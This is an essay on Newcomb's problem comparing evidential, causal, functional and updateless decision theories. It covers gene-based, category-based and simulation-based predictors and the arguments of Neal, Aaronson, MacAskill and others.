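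Neal suspects that the tickle defence is "perhaps too clever" an explanation of why nearly everyone would smoke, and thinks people may just be reasoning causally. Neal also describes a version of the smoking lesion without a tickle. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but smokers still get more cancer. Since everyone has the same desires and beliefs, the lesion must affect how people decide, perhaps by making them more likely to follow CDT. The agent then learns nothing about whether she has the lesion until she decides, so under EDT it seems she shouldn't smoke.

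The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Ellery Eells reject this possibility. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would cause smoking even in people who had never heard of the correlation, which a preference for one decision theory over another couldn't explain. Eells argues that a common cause can influence a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her decision rule. Neal replies to Ahmed that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation. In reply to Eells, Neal points out that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people can hold mistaken views about decision theory for a very long time.

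This seems right, and it means that EDT cannot rely on the tickle defence in every medical case. It also means that an EDT agent may still one-box against a marker program if the marker influences how she reasons, not just how she feels.

### The genetic Newcomb problem

LessWrong users debated a case very similar to the marker program. In it, a study has found that most two-boxers have a certain gene and that one-boxers don't. The predictor looks only at the agent's DNA and fills box B if the gene is absent. The user who posed the problem expected most readers to take one box, and asked how it differed from a medical case in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, where a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. Most readers would chew the gum in that case. Yet whether the predictor fills box B depends only on a gene, much as the abscesses in the medical case result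 from one.

One participant, who would one-box and also refuse to smoke in the lesion problem, argued that a gene is just like source code. On this view, an agent who takes both boxes because her genes are already fixed makes the same mistake as a program that takes both because its code is already fixed.

Another participant replied with an example in which some people have a gene that makes them sneeze in bright light. Suppose the predictor shines a light at you and pays you $1,000 if you don't sneeze. She also pays you $1,000,000 if you have the gene, whether or not you sneeze. Sneezing is good evidence that you have the gene, but if you can hold the sneeze back, you obviously should.

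The sneeze is a good analogy for the marker program but a poor one for the brain program, because someone who stifles a sneeze still has the gene, whereas an agent's reasoning her way to two-boxing is what the brain program is designed to predict.

Dai, who proposed UDT, thought the answer depended on how the predictor chose that gene. Suppose she chose it because it was the gene most common among two-boxers, and that people who follow UDT tend to share a gene. If they all two-box, she may pick their gene and their boxes will be empty, but if they all one-box, she will pick a different gene. UDT may then recommend one-boxing, because the agent's decision is also the decision of many people in the study. But if the predictor picked a gene at random and it happened to correlate with two-boxing, UDT agents could not influence her choice. The same number of boxes would be full whatever they did,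 so they should take both.

The marker program's code would be the same in both cases. The difference would be its author's reason for choosing 1234567, which an agent won't find by reading the program.

### Sorting people into categories

In August 2026, Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, worked out in detail how someone could run Newcomb's problem today with a predictor of this kind. Neal sorts people into 16 categories using four ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The method only requires the proportion of one-boxers to differ between categories, as the proportions of people who like popcorn or play backgammon surely do.

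Asking people what they would do in a hypothetical game isn't reliable enough, so Neal's predictor has to cheat at first. She tells a sample of people that they are playing for real against a predictor with a certain accuracy, and perhaps bribes others to say that she predicted them correctly. She then checks whether the sample's choices would let her achieve that accuracy. If not, she advertises a lower accuracy to a new sample. Once she can achieve the accuracy she advertises, she can run the game honestly.

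She also has to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, which usually requires some randomness. Let wᵢ be the share of the population in category i, qᵢ the proportion of that category who take one box, and pᵢ the probability with which she predicts one-boxing for its members. Her accuracy is then:

For one-boxers: Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

For two-boxers: Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor predicted the majority choice in each category, she would be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, she always predicts one-boxing for the smaller category and predicts it 13.9% of the time for the larger one. She is then right about 77.0% of both groups. In an example with three categories, her accuracy is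 70.7%.

Neal invented the proportions in these examples, so his results aren't evidence of how predictable people really are. The closest thing to data comes from an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people, falsely, that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. Still, EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%, and it would be surprising if nobody could predict better than that.

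A bigger difficulty is that if the agent knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice is no longer evidence about the box. Neal finds that a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger overlooks this. In the story, a philosophy student takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. She says the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy. Since her friends all favour two-boxing, she could have worked out that the box was empty, and then taking both would have been right even under EDT.

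Gene variants avoid this problem, because few people know which ones they have. Neal shows that an agent who has no idea which category she is in should trust the predictor's overall accuracy. But she may know things about herself that the predictor doesn't. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time, but an agent who knows that she belongs to an unusual fifth of the population should expect it to be right only 56% of the time. EDT still recommends taking one box at that accuracy.

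### Why Neal would take both boxes

Neal's own numbers show why two-boxing can look right in such a game. In the example with two categories, the average winnings are:

| | Box B is full | Average one-boxer | Average two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 13.9% of the time | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller category | Always | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31.1% of the time | $770,000 | $231,000 |

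Two-boxers do better by $1,000 in each category, but one-boxers do much better overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because about 73% of one-boxers belong to the smaller category, where the box is always full, compared with about 11% of two-boxers, although taking one box doesn't move anyone into that category.

Neal argues for two-boxing using an even simpler game, the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, and fills all the boxes if most people would take one box. The agent knows that either 80% or 20% of people would take one box, but not which. If she considers herself typical, taking one box makes her 80% confident that most people would do the same. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

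But everyone in this game has the same amount in box B. If the boxes are full, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. If they are empty, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. One-boxers can't use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxers, because the two-boxers in any given population are richer. A follower of EDT could reply that she doesn't know which population she is in, and that one-boxers are richer on average across the possibilities. That reply is consistent, but it is less attractive when the other players are her neighbours and their boxes have the same contents as hers.

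Neal then returns to individual predictions with a story about a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their food, the books they have read and their genes. Any of these might influence how they choose. The predictor might be using church membership, library records or bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. The agent has only a vague idea why. Neal argues that if the agent knew exactly how her choice was connected with the prediction, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Neal concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know which connection is real, because the same is true of every possible connection.

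John Pollock had used a similar argument in 2010, about a gene that predicts people's choices. He argued that an agent should take both boxes after a genetic test, whichever variant she has, so she should also take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem. Her choice is evidence of what is in the box only before she learns the result, so it can be rational to choose differently afterwards. This is the same dispute as in the case of the informed friend, except that the information comes from a test.

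Neal tries to break the deadlock by asking whether an agent should pay to find out if she has the lesion that affects people's decision rules. Neal thinks EDT would tell her to pay and then to smoke whatever the result, which seems "clearly irrational". However, EDT recommends this only if paying is a good sign. If half of the people who pay for Pollock's test have the one-boxing variant, paying and then taking both boxes is worth $500,500, far less than the $990,000 from one-boxing untested with a 99% predictor. If 99% of them have it, paying and then taking both boxes is worth $990,500, and EDT does recommend the test. Neal's objection therefore depends on who buys such tests, though an EDT agent who avoids a free test so that she can keep one-boxing seems little more rational.

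FDT recommends two-boxing in most of these games, for much the same reason as CDT. But the predictor learned the proportions by watching other people choose. If many of them reasoned as the agent does, her decision function helped determine those proportions, so one-boxing could be better for her, as Dai argued about the genetic study.

### The Scots and the English

Predictors who rely on correlations are a problem for FDT because much of its appeal came from recommending one-boxing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. She could also look at the agent's past behaviour, or paint box A the agent's favourite colour because she knows he will find it hard to leave. Bentham's Bulldog adds a predictor who checks whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed.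 None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing against them all. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would work like this. He adds that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts the recommendation and denies that it is a problem. It argues that two-boxing is correct if the agent's decision procedure has no influence on the prediction, whatever first motivated people to develop FDT. Armstrong agrees. He thinks a Scot who keeps one-boxing against this predictor overestimates her intelligence and would do better to take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

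Demski is more sympathetic to the objection. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, he agrees that FDT seems to two-box more often than we would like, but he doubts that anyone should one-box against such a crude predictor. He also thinks the link between nationality and choice might be more than a correlation. Suppose 10% of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and it now leads them to two-box. If a Scot who heard it considers one-boxing, she should perhaps imagine the rest of that 10% one-boxing too.

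Whether this helps her depends on the other Scots. If 45% of them take one box, the change would raise the figure to 55%, and a predictor who goes by the majority would fill every Scot's box. If only 30% do, the figure would rise to 40% and the boxes would stay empty. With $1,000,000 at stake, FDT recommends one-boxing if her chance of tipping the majority is even slightly more than one in 1,000.

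MacAskill's examples are also less damaging to FDT once we ask what the agent knows. Most people know their nationality, so a Scot who knows the predictor's rule also knows that her box is full, and EDT, like FDT, tells her to take both boxes. If she doesn't know the rule, FDT recommends two-boxing only if she is almost certain that the predictor isn't modelling her reasoning. The theories clearly disagree when she knows that the predictor uses some fixed trait, such as a genetic marker, but doesn't know whether she has it. In that case, the comparison with the smoking lesion makes FDT's answer fairly easy to defend.

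### Does FDT change its answer too abruptly?

MacAskill's second objection begins with a physical process, like the lesion, that makes people one-box and also directly causes money to be in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. He then changes the case so that the process affects the money only through another agent, who examines the process and fills the box if it will make the player one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend one-boxing, and asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through another agent.

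Armstrong and *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* would both recommend taking two boxes against someone who checks the player's gene and fills a box accordingly. Both base this on whether the prediction depends on the player's decision, regardless of whether a person made the prediction.

But MacAskill also describes a series of cases that this reply doesn't cover, in which the physical process becomes slightly more complicated at each step until it is a full predictor. At some step FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that such a small physical change could make that difference.

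Armstrong accepts the switch and says that it happens more than once:

| Predictor | What Armstrong's version of FDT recommends |
|---|---|
| Looks only at nationality | Two boxes |
| Is a shrewd judge of character | Usually two boxes |
| Simulates the agent | One box |
| Simulates an agent who can tell whether she is in the simulation | One box in the simulation, two in reality |

The advice changes when the agent finds an exploitable mapping between her decision and the prediction, or learns how to get around the prediction. With a shrewd judge, the agent would like to convey that she will one-box only if the judge is good enough to detect it, but this is hard to do.

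Demski replies that in any theory that compares expected values, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation, for example when one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1. This includes CDT, since an agent may be unsure what causes what, and a small change in her probabilities can change which act has the higher expected value.

In Newcomb's problem, very little is at stake near the point where FDT's advice suddenly switches, because the expected gain from one-boxing changes gradually. If d is again the probability that the prediction would have matched the agent's decision whichever way she decided, one-boxing is better by d × $1,000,000 − $1,000. One-boxing therefore costs her $100 on average when d is 0.0009 and gains her $100 when d is 0.0011.

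This answers the complaint about abruptness as long as d rises gradually along MacAskill's series. If a process begins to represent her decision function at a precise step, and she knows which step, d will jump there. FDT's defenders have no theory that locates such a step or rules one out.

### A gene and a simulation that always agree

In the version of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog removes the series and compares two predictors. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $3,000 or nothing. A gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, and two-boxing doesn't cause people to have the gene. One predictor checks whether the agent has the gene. The other simulates the agent and is also right 99.9% of the time. The simulation is wrong about exactly the people whose choices don't match their gene,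 so the two methods always give the same prediction.

According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT recommends two-boxing when the predictor uses the gene test and one-boxing when she uses the simulation. This conflicts with a principle he finds very obvious, that if two methods always make the same predictions, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used. To support the principle, he imagines that she uses both. Each method sends a signal to the machine that fills box B, and the first signal to arrive determines what goes in. Since the signals always match, their order can't affect how much money is in the box.

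One reader replied that FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. If FDT persuades an agent with the two-boxing gene to take one box, her choice no longer matches her gene, so by the terms of the story she is one of the people the simulation gets wrong. It predicts two-boxing, and her box is empty. The simulation's prediction therefore matches her gene even when she reasons her way to a different choice, and an FDT agent should treat it as a genetic test.

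This reply is convincing if the two methods would agree whatever she decided. But the story may mean only that they have agreed about everyone so far. Two lamps might always have gone on and off together, one because it is wired to a switch and the other because its timer happens to match the times when people use the switch. Their record doesn't show that both would respond if you pressed the switch now. Similarly, if the agent's decision function had given a different output, a real simulation might have predicted a different choice, but her gene would have been the same.

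On this reading, FDT treats the methods differently, and its recommendation depends on which signal is likely to arrive first. If each is equally likely to arrive first, one-boxing increases the probability of a full box by about 0.499. That increase is worth $1,497, which is more than the $1,000 given up, so FDT recommends one-boxing. If the gene test's signal is very likely to arrive first, FDT recommends taking both boxes.

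Bentham's Bulldog would say the lamps are a poor comparison, because pressing a switch causes a lamp to light, while the agent's choice causes neither prediction. That is true, and a causal decision theorist will see no relevant difference between the simulation and the gene test. But a one-boxer who accepts the principle in this form and one-boxes against simulations must also one-box against the gene test. She then has to explain why she would still smoke in the lesion problem.

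## When the predictor works by simulating the agent

FDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor who simulates the agent, because the simulation computes the agent's decision function. A follower of CDT can also choose one box, but for a different reason. A detailed enough simulation would have the agent's thoughts and believe it was facing two real boxes, so the agent can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled box B yet, and choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it.

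*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that CDT recommends one-boxing because the player might be the predictor's simulation, and that this involves no backward causation. The predictor scans the player and simulates her in a fake game, where the simulation is told that the prediction is already final. The simulation chooses, the predictor fills the real box B to match, and then the real player chooses. Only the simulation's choice affects the prediction, but neither of them knows which one she is.

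CDT already recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in a comment on *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post about the simulation argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and called Newcomb's problem a standard case of choices that change over time. Aaronson replied that the problem is strange because the two moments are supposed to be identical. An agent who might be the simulation can't tell whether she is choosing before the prediction or after it.

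### Why a predictor might need a full simulation

Aaronson argues that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting everything else about you. Suppose the predictor's smugness reminds you of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who told you off for hiding candy bars. You count the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", get 27, and take one box because the number is odd. To foresee this, the predictor has to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy. You could have based your choice on any other memory or feeling, so a predictor who never fails must be able to work out all of them. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after the "NP-complete" problems of computer science, where a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving them all.

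A reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, which may involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson answered that you could make the choice depend on the rest of your brain, but most people don't choose that way. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a player knew and accepted it. The argument would therefore be weakest for people who accept it and always act on it, because the predictor could forecast their choice without simulating them, and CDT would then tell them to take both boxes.

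The case that the predictor must simulate people is stronger if it is almost never wrong about anyone. Neal thinks that sorting people into categories could never be, say, 99.99% accurate, because some people's choices depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To get these people right, the predictor would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in, which would have to be sealed off from the outside world.

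Nobody can simulate a human player today, and a perfect simulation may be impossible even in principle, because quantum physics rules out copying an unknown physical state exactly. An imperfect copy might be good enough if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain. Neal guesses that one could probably create a conscious being very like the player, but that for some players this being would often choose differently.

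A computer program is much easier to copy, and in a sealed artificial environment its copy would make the same choice. But Neal is reluctant to apply his conclusions to programs, because it isn't clear whether two computers running the same program in identical surroundings would contain two conscious beings or one.

### The causal calculation

Suppose the agent cares only about how much money the real player receives. There are four possibilities, depending on who she is and what the other one does. Neal gives the payoffs:

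| | She is real and the simulation chose one box | She is real and the simulation chose both | She is the simulation and the real player will take one box | She is the simulation and the real player will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

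Two-boxing is always better if she is real, and one-boxing is always better if she is the simulation. Since she doesn't know which she is, neither act dominates the other. Let s be her probability that she is the simulation. Then, according to CDT:

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

This is positive whenever s is above 1/1001. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, as Neal assumes, one-boxing is better by $499,500. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* also uses a probability of one half, and treats the other one's choice as a coin toss. On those assumptions, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750, so the difference is again $499,500.

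The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, because CDT counts only what this agent's own choice causes. EDT also treats her choice as evidence about what the other agent does. If the two choices match with probability R, the gain from one-boxing under EDT is $999,000 × R, which is nearly twice the causal figure when R is close to 1. The figures differ only because CDT counts one agent's contribution and EDT counts both. If both agents take one box instead of two, each contributes $499,500, and the real player ends up $999,000 richer.

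The real player would do best if the simulation took one box and she took both. A reader, Jeff Erickson, suggested roughly this plan to Aaronson, who replied that the simulated player and the real one are "the same" person and will do the same thing. Neal treats them as two people who make separate decisions. The plan fails on this view too, because neither knows which part to carry out.

Neal uses this result to defend CDT. One-boxing seems most attractive when the predictor is almost perfect, and EDT's supporters count this in their favour. If a predictor can be that accurate only by simulating the agent, CDT recommends one-boxing in those cases too. Neal thinks two-boxing is right when the predictor is less accurate and relies on categories, so he concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in both cases. This defence depends on there being no way to predict people almost perfectly without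 simulating them.

### "I know I am not a simulation"

The argument works only if the simulation is conscious, or at least can't tell that it is a simulation. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a mind is a mind, whatever it is made of. Critics of functionalism can say that the predictor's computer has no experiences. The agent, who does have experiences, would then know that she is real. In that case, Neal thinks she should treat the simulation like any other predictor based on correlations, and take both boxes.

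An agent might reason that she is conscious and therefore real, and so take both boxes. She would be right about being real but would find box B empty, because an accurate simulation of her would have reasoned the same way and also taken both boxes. She could still say, as two-boxers do in the original problem, that she took everything available to her.

She also has to be very confident that the simulation has no experiences. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, and divides that 1% equally between being real and being the simulation. Then s is 0.005, about five times the threshold. She should take both boxes only if she puts the chance that it has experiences below about 0.2%. The same goes for someone who only suspects that the predictor uses simulations, a case Neal sets aside. With today's technology, it would be reasonable to put that chance far below 0.2%.

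Another worry is that a predictor who can simulate people might have invented the whole game, with no real player and no money to win. Neal admits that this would be a serious concern in practice, but it doesn't favour either choice, since neither would earn anything.

### Why would a simulation help?

The predictor will probably switch the simulation off soon after the simulation has chosen. A selfish simulation therefore has no reason to care how much money the real agent then receives. An agent who would be selfish in this way should choose as if she were real, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is a simulation. CDT then recommends two-boxing, as usual.

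Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, because the simulation has almost exactly the real player's thoughts and can't rule out being her. Neal even doubts that the attitude is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about the exact person she is now would have no reason to care about her own future either. This argument seems to overlook that many people care about their own future because it will develop from their present life. The real player's future doesn't develop from the simulation's life.

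Aaronson treats the simulation's concern for the real player's earnings as part of the problem's setup, since the goal was always to maximise those earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that a simulation may lack this concern, but suggests that a designer would want to build it into an agent. The designer's reason is a good one, but it doesn't apply to a simulation that lacks the concern.

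The agent doesn't need to care much about the real player for one-boxing to be better. Suppose the probability that she is the simulation is s, and that, as the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real player at c times a dollar for herself. One-boxing is then better when s × c × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000. If s is one half, c only has to be above 0.001, which means she would rather the real player got $1,000 than get one dollar herself.

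### When random choice is best

With one simulation, the agent gains nothing by choosing at random. Aaronson considers a predictor who fills box B with the same probability that the player takes one box, as in Bell and colleagues' game, and the player again does best by always taking one box. But a predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three simulations, where the real player and all three simulations independently take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the simulations do so is:

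q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real player then receives $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p) on average. The best value of p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times, and it yields an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. If only one of the three simulations takes both boxes, the majority still takes one, so a small chance of two-boxing barely lowers q, and the real player sometimes gets the extra $1,000.

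Neal then asks whether the agent would want to randomise while making the decision. She has a one in four chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. She has a three in four chance of being a simulation, but then her choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her gain from one-boxing is therefore:

−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

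This is zero at the same p, about 0.99983. If the others one-box more often than that, they disagree too rarely for her vote to matter, and she should take both boxes. If they one-box slightly less often, she should take only one. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated players as one person who must always make the same choice.

The formula also allows a much worse outcome. If she expects the others to take both boxes, her vote can't change the majority, so under CDT she should take both as well. If all four reason this way, the real player gets $1,000. This is a problem for the claim that CDT always gets Newcomb's problem right. For a related betting game, Neal suggests choosing the self-consistent plan with the highest expected value, which would rule out the bad outcome here. But this adds a rule to CDT, whereas a UDT agent compares the values of p directly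 and chooses the best one.

### A full box that may never exist

Simulation also changes what CDT recommends when the boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A on seeing both boxes full. To find out by simulation, she has to show the simulated agent a full box B. An agent who sees $1,000,000 may therefore be the simulated one, whose choice determines whether the real box B is filled.

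If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the real box B to be full. A real player who follows the best policy then gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 she would get if box B were empty. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when s is above 1/1000. If she sees an empty box, she can conclude that she is real, because the predictor had no reason to simulate that situation, and she takes both boxes. UDT recommends the same policy. The policy is also consistent with MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which applies only to agents who are certain what each option will bring.

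Seeing the million can be evidence that the agent is the simulation. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent would take both boxes. Her simulation always sees a full box, but the real player sees one only 1 time in 100. If she gives the simulation and the real player equal weight, she should be about 99% sure that she is the simulation, which gives her a very strong reason to take one box.

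The argument is less decisive in MacAskill's Bomb, even if the predictor simulated an agent looking at the bomb. An agent who expects to pay the $100 would see the bomb whether she was real or simulated, so she has an even chance of being real and, under CDT, should pay. An agent who expects to take the left-hand box should be almost certain that she is the simulation, because a real agent with that expectation would almost never see a bomb, so under CDT she should take it. CDT therefore supports whichever choice the agent already expected to make, while under FDT everyone should take the left-hand box.

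She would also want to know what happens to the simulation next. One reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated player would find on opening the box. Another suggested that the predictor could end the simulation once it knew what it needed. If the box held a bomb, a conscious simulation would have good reason to want to be ended before it opened the box.

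### Does the predictor lie?

The predictor tells the simulation that she has already made her prediction, which is false. With transparent boxes, she also shows it money that isn't there. An agent sure that the predictor never lied would conclude that it was real, and under CDT it would take both boxes. But the simulation would trust the predictor too, so it would also take both, and the real box would be empty.

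An honest predictor could tell both the simulation and the real player, "Either I am simulating you or I have already made my prediction." This is true whoever hears it, and it doesn't affect the calculation for an agent who cares only about the real player's money. If the predictor told only the real player that she was real, CDT would recommend taking both boxes. The simulation would probably have chosen one box, so the real player would leave with $1,001,000, and the prediction would be wrong. If the predictor told the simulation the same thing, hearing it would no longer be evidence of being real.

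A two-boxer can object that the original problem rules out this uncertainty, because the agent is supposed to know that the contents of box B are settled. Neal allows this reading, but would then say that a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. A two-boxer who thinks a predictor could be that accurate without simulating anyone will reject this conclusion.

### How this differs from FDT

A predictor might prove from the agent's source code what she will do, or work it out the way a programmer can tell what a short program returns without running it. If the predictor's calculation contains nobody who is wondering which box to take, s is zero and CDT recommends two-boxing. FDT still recommends one-boxing, whether or not the calculation is conscious, provided that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

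The simulation argument has an advantage over FDT because it doesn't require working out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output. The agent and the simulation are two individuals, and each makes a decision that has ordinary effects. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* compares the agent's uncertainty to that of someone who knows she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. She can still reason about causes without knowing which she is.

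But CDT still needs a way to decide which processes the agent might be. An exact copy seems to count and a paper record of her genes doesn't, but it is hard to say whether a rough model of her deliberation does. This resembles FDT's difficulty with approximate predictors. To take one box, an FDT agent needs slightly more than a one in 1,000 chance that the prediction depends on her decision function, while a CDT agent needs almost the same chance that she is the simulation. Someone who thinks a rough model could track her decision without having any thoughts might put the chance of that dependence at 50% and the chance that she is the simulation at zero. She would then take one box under FDT and both under CDT.
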